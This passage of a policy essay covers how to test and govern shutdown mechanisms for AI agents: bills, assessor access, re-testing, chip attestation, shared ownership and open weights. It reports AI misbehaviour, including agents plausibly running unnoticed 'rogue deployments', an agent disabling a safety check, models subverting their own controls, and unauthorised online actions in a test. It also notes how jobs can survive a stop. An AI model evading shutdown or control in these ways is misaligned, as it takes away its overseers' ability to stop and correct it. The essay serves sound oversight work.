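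These findings are compatible, because Vermeer describes a company switching off its own machines, while Colgan and colleagues describe officials acting without the company's help. If officials cannot act quickly on their own, a shutdown order depends on the company's stop mechanism, which strengthens the case for testing that mechanism beforehand. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to carry out the decision.

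Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that processors could require a regular permission signal, perhaps every minute, and stop if none arrived. Shutdown would then not depend on the company noticing an emergency. But whoever sends the signal would have great power, and a fault in it could stop processors used by hospitals and others that had done nothing wrong.

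### Government power over speech and services

Whoever can shut off a chatbot can also limit what people read and write with it. For example, China's rules, which Perez describes as built to control information, require providers to stop generating illegal content and let regulators suspend a service that refuses to make corrections.

The American bill has a different purpose, but some of its wording is broad. It would require companies to be able to suspend any account or pattern of use that they or the Secretary identified as risking a violation of law or of the product's terms of service. That goes well beyond stopping an AI system that is out of control. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario also has no minimum level of harm, so it might cover an agent that disabled a safety check without permission in order to finish a task.

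Supporters can reply that companies already suspend accounts for breaking their terms, and that the Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident. The bill requires consultation with two other senior officials and a report to Congress. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and could challenge it in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force in the meantime, which is sensible if a system is causing serious harm but could be very damaging if the Secretary has made a mistake.

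The government can already stop AI services under laws written for other purposes. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, the department cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but did not disclose a specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

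The bill's sponsors draw a similar lesson. They describe the use of an export law as awkward and call for clear authority and a clear process. This answers part of the objection to state power, since blocking the bill would leave the government with the powers it used in June. The concern about breadth remains, but Congress could address it by adding a minimum level of harm and removing violations of a product's terms of service.

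### Disruption

The June order also showed how disruptive a stop can be. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, almost three weeks after the order.

The draft bill includes provisions meant to limit such disruption. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version. These provisions answer the objection only if the milder measures work. Because each measure is a separate mechanism, a company that can shut a model down completely may be unable to disable one capability or exclude one group of users. If nobody tests the milder measures beforehand, a full shutdown may be the only option in an emergency.

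Verifying a full shutdown of a widely used service might mean interrupting that service, just as a full test of a plant's shutdown valve often means stopping production. A verifier could run most of the tests on a separate copy with simulated users, but this would not show that the shutdown works under the real service's load.

### How soon to write a test into law

The Carnegie Endowment warns that lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, but leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. Acting early is risky for stop tests because there is no agreed standard method. For example, a law that required shutdown within ten seconds might encourage companies to measure only when the main program ends and ignore everything it had started. Congress or California could instead require an independent test before deployment, with a stated end point, and leave the detailed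 method to standards that a regulator can update.

Two of the companies that such a law would affect support outside testing in general. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions to become better able to evaluate models before deployment. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside independent assessment, because these models may have new capabilities and poorly understood risks. A law based on that argument could require tests of what a model can do and still leave the stop mechanism untested.

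## Access, updates and shared ownership: the practical obstacles

Outside assessors already test some advanced models under agreements with the developers. These agreements determine what the assessors can see, which is often only the model. But a stop mechanism also includes the harness, the scheduler, the credentials and the staff who answer alerts, and assessors cannot test these by sending prompts to a model.

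### What outsiders can examine today

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which twelve companies describe how they manage catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was whether a third party verifies that a company's containment measures are sufficient. On a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, no company scored above 25:

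| Score for third-party verification of containment | Companies |
|---|---|
| 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 10% | Cohere, G42, Microsoft |
| 0% | Amazon, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

"Containment" here means security that stops people from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out. This overlaps with a containment boundary but leaves out much of what an agent can reach, such as a customer's database. Amazon scored highest for containment measures overall, at 74 per cent, because its framework describes them in detail, but it scored zero for outside verification. Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 25 per cent for outside verification. Anthropic received credit for audits it planned but had not made mandatory. OpenAI received credit for security audits for models at its "High" level of capability, but it gave no detail for the "Critical" level above it.

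All twelve companies also scored zero on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

Outsiders have gained more access since then. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, these teams examined subjects such as deception, cyberattacks and long autonomous tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol over a remote connection and could read its raw reasoning. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

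METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people knowing. An ordinary stop order might not reach such a group.

The newest arrangements place assessors inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

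OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Under one agreement, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

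None of these evaluations is described as including a timed test of a stop mechanism. Apollo's pilot comes closest, but a switch can fail even if no model tampers with it. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models can escape from sandboxes, but it used simulations rather than a developer's own installation. The institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may have tested a stop mechanism without publishing the result.

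Embedded assessors could at least run such a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports this, since the model that did most to drive the attack was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the controls and procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment.

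Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. A claim such as "we can stop every run of this model within ten minutes" would suit this approach well, because a single process still running after that time would disprove it.

How much an assessor sees may also depend on how persistently it asks for data. OpenAI first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises investigating the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, partly because METR had pointed out gaps in the data, and provided a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter why OpenAI had limited the period covered and whether it had refused METR anything. Even an assessor that receives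 everything it requests within the agreed scope can miss evidence outside that scope.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An assessor needs people inside the company who can explain its systems and find its records. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR's technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

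OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

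Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them. They write that Wang had been given the email access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting outside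 auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies acting on pretexts and says it has not abandoned its safety commitment.

OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The company did not end its work with METR, one of the four assessors it signed in November. But employees who do not know what they may tell an assessor are likely to say less, whichever account is right.

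The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. For a stop test, the company and the assessor could agree in writing beforehand which records the assessor will receive and who may answer its questions. That would protect both employees and confidential information.

### How long a finding lasts

Any change to the configuration can make a finding obsolete, but different changes call for different re-tests:

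| Change | What might go wrong | Smallest useful re-test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The agent delegates more work, or ignores a stop message that the old version obeyed | Repeat the compliance trials and stop the agent under full load |
| New tool | The tool starts work that the shutdown controller does not record | Stop the agent while it is using the tool, then search for residual activity |
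| Changed permission | The agent can now start servers or edit the stop mechanism | List what each credential can reach and retry the forbidden actions |
| Changed network rule | A route to the internet opens, or the controller loses contact with some machines | Repeat the connection test and one full stop |
| New harness or scheduler | The new software loses track of jobs | Repeat the whole test |
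| New staff or contact details | An alert reaches nobody | Hold a drill |

A finding can also become outdated even if nobody changes the system. For example, if the shutdown controller identifies itself with a digital certificate valid for a year, the shutdown may fail when the certificate expires.

Full tests take too long to repeat after every change. If a company updates its harness every week, a series of 59 one-hour trials would take up more than a third of the time each version is in use, and a series covering all eight conditions would be out of date before it ended.

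A practical compromise is to run a short test before each new version goes live and the full series less often. Relying on the short test means assuming that everything it doesn't cover still works. The developer should not decide alone which earlier findings still hold, since it has a reason to call every change minor. The assessor and developer could agree on a list of changes that require a re-test, and the developer would have to justify any exception.

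Designing the stop to depend on fewer parts also helps. A switch that cuts the agent's network access and credentials works the same way whichever model is running, so most of the findings about it still hold when the model changes. The new model might still use its tools in ways that create new kinds of residual activity, so the short test should include at least one full stop. Results on shutdown compliance apply only to the model version tested, so the record should keep them separate from findings about the switch.

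### Fingerprints and signed statements from chips

Re-testing after a change works only if the assessor learns of the change. A cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration can reveal it. The assessor hashes every file that affects shutdown or containment, then hashes the list of those hashes. If the final hash changes, comparing the old and new lists shows which files differ. If only the network rules differ, the assessor may need to repeat only the tests that depend on them.

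This method is too sensitive in one respect, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the hash as much as removing the Stop button. It also covers only files that the assessor can read, which often excludes the model itself, and it works poorly for live credentials and queued jobs, which change constantly while the agent works. A hash also doesn't prove that the company is running the files it handed over. Matching proved code to deployed code raises the same difficulty.

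Hardware attestation deals with that last problem. Some processors can produce a signed statement of what they are running, in four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key, and the manufacturer publishes a way to check signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads and stores them where that software cannot change them.
3. The assessor sends the machine a new random number. The chip signs the number together with the stored hashes, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
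4. The assessor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the test record.

The assessor then knows what the machine loaded, but not whether an attacker has since exploited a flaw in it. The method also relies on the manufacturer being trustworthy and the key staying secret. Someone who physically possesses the machine, possibly an employee of the company under assessment, may be able to extract the key.

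Attestation also covers only the machines that someone checks. A company could obtain valid statements from a thousand servers while another version of the agent runs on a server it didn't check. Attestation of known machines would not have revealed the model version that OpenAI overlooked in its July shutdown.

For now, the best approach is probably to fingerprint every file the company controls and use attestation for the few machines that enforce the stop, such as the shutdown controller and the network gateway. The assessor can look for forgotten machines by comparing the company's inventory with the cloud provider's bills, since the provider has a strong interest in charging for everything that runs.

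### One agent with four owners

Even with full access to the developer, an assessor may be able to examine only part of the stop mechanism. In a briefing from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Feldgoise and colleagues describe possible stops at many levels, including chips, data centres, networks and access to a model's interface. One or more owners have technical control over each level.

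A stop can be narrow or broad at each level. The owner of a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building, and a network operator can block one internet address or cut connections between many. Blocking one address may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require several broader, coordinated stops. Before ordering any stop, officials would need to know where the activity comes from, which intervention would cause the least disruption, and how to contact the owner of the infrastructure involved.

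Suppose that an insurance company uses an agent to settle small claims. Four parties own parts of the system:

| Party | What it owns | What it can stop | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model | Replies to the agent's requests | Jobs already waiting in the scheduler |
| Cloud provider | The servers and scheduler | The agent's program and scheduled jobs | Whether a payment is legitimate |
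| Payment company | The payment tool | New payments and some pending ones | Work the agent does with other tools |
| Insurer | The agent's permissions and the claims records | The agent's access to claims | The other parties' queues |

At 10:00 the insurer withdraws the agent's permission to pay claims. The payment company's system checks for withdrawn permissions only every 15 minutes, and its next check is at 10:15. At 10:10 a scheduled job on the cloud provider's servers retries a payment that failed earlier. The job is an ordinary script that runs without the model, and the payment goes through. Each party's system worked as documented, and each party could have passed a test of its own part.

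Shared ownership also makes failures more frequent. If a full stop requires all four parts to work, and each independently works 99 per cent of the time, about one stop in 25 will fail. If each party updates its part once a month on a different day, the configuration changes about once a week.

None of the four parties can test the whole system alone. The insurer is best placed to commission a test because it has a relationship with every supplier and would bear much of the loss. But it cannot authorise an assessor to interfere with servers that the cloud provider shares among many customers. The insurer's contracts could require each supplier to join a drill with test accounts, provide its logs and give notice of changes.

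A small insurer has little power to demand a joint stop test from a large cloud company. A supplier could instead publish a standard test that any customer's assessor can run. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, considers both access and repeatable tests important. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that would have the US standards agency NIST develop standards and best practices for controlling agents. Those standards could include a joint stop test.

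### Copies of open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and no single mechanism can stop all the copies. The developer can remove the file from its website but not from other people's computers. Each copy has its own operator and harness. Stopping every copy would require reaching every operator, or the chips and networks they use, and nobody has a complete list of them.

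This independence can be useful. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with a model running on its own machines, so no outside company could have switched the model off during the emergency.

An assessor can still test one installation of an open model, sometimes more thoroughly than they could test a hosted model. If a hospital runs the model on its own servers, the assessor can hash the weights, inspect the harness and cut the power. The result would apply only to that hospital's installation, because another operator could retrain the model until it ignores orders to stop, or build a harness with no stop mechanism.

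The best available approach is to treat publishing the weights as irreversible. An outside party should test the model before publication, while the developer can still withhold it, and should assume that someone will remove its safeguards. After publication, assessors can certify individual installations, but the operators who cause the most concern are unlikely to ask for a certificate.

### The cost of testing a live service

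McEachran warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. A company that depends on a service for payments or medical records has good reason to object to a test during working hours.

The easiest time to test a full shutdown is before the service has any customers, when the assessor can fill it with simulated users, stop everything and restart it without interrupting anyone. After launch, partial tests are the main option, as they are in process plants. If a service runs on 20 groups of servers, the operator could stop one group each week and move its users to the others, testing all 20 in under five months.

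Those weekly tests would not show whether the controller can stop all 20 groups at once. Testing that requires either a full-size copy, which may be very expensive, or an occasional planned outage. A planned outage also lets customers test their own emergency plans.

### What to publish

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. A stop test produces information that could help them. If a published record shows that the controller misses jobs created through one service, an attacker learns where to put work so that it survives a shutdown. An AI agent with internet access could read the record too.

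The assessor can write a public version and a full version of the record. The public version would state who ran the test and when, the end point, the conditions, the verdict and a hash of the full record. A regulator or another custodian would hold the full version. If the secret part has only a few possible values, such as one of 50 services, someone could hash each version until one matched. Adding a long random number to the full record before hashing it prevents this.

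A developer can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, so the assessor needs the right to say that something is missing, even if it cannot say what. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident includes a statement about redactions, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If the developer and assessor disagree about a redaction, the custodian could decide.

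A serious fault also needs a repair deadline. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Assessors could do the same, but the public record should state from the first day that the shutdown failed.

### Liability

An assessor could face claims if a test causes damage, for example by stopping a service that a hospital was using. Even expert testers face this risk, since a model took unauthorised actions online during a test at the UK AI Security Institute. An assessor who tries to break through a boundary may also violate computer-misuse laws if one of the system's owners has not consented. Written permission from every owner, agreed limits and insurance would cover most of these risks.

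A certificate may also turn out to be wrong, and an insurer that relied on it and lost millions may sue the assessor. Unlimited liability could drive out small non-profit assessors, which are among the few organisations with the necessary skills, but complete immunity would give assessors less reason to be careful.

A reasonable compromise is to cap damages for honest mistakes but not for recklessness or fraud. German law, for example, caps what a company's financial auditor must pay for ordinary negligence. A precise certificate also helps, because certifying only that "the main process and all scheduled jobs ended within four minutes in 59 trials" does not promise that the agent can never escape.

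### Who pays

Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for embedded assessors. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic supplied METR's team with equipment and a place to work. For a stop test, the assessor should at least record the evidence on its own equipment, since a developer that controls the assessor's computers might be able to alter the records.

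An assessor that declines a fee avoids one conflict of interest, but someone must still cover the cost of using the developer's models. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI gave METR free use of its models in an amount that few non-profits could afford to buy. If the agreement fixed the amount of free use before a test began, the assessor would not have to ask the developer for more during the test.

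Some reformers have proposed paying assessors' fees from a common fund, but this would not be enough if each developer still chose its own assessor. A regulator or the fund's trustees could assign each developer an assessor for a fixed term of several years, so that the developer could not replace the assessor after one bad result.
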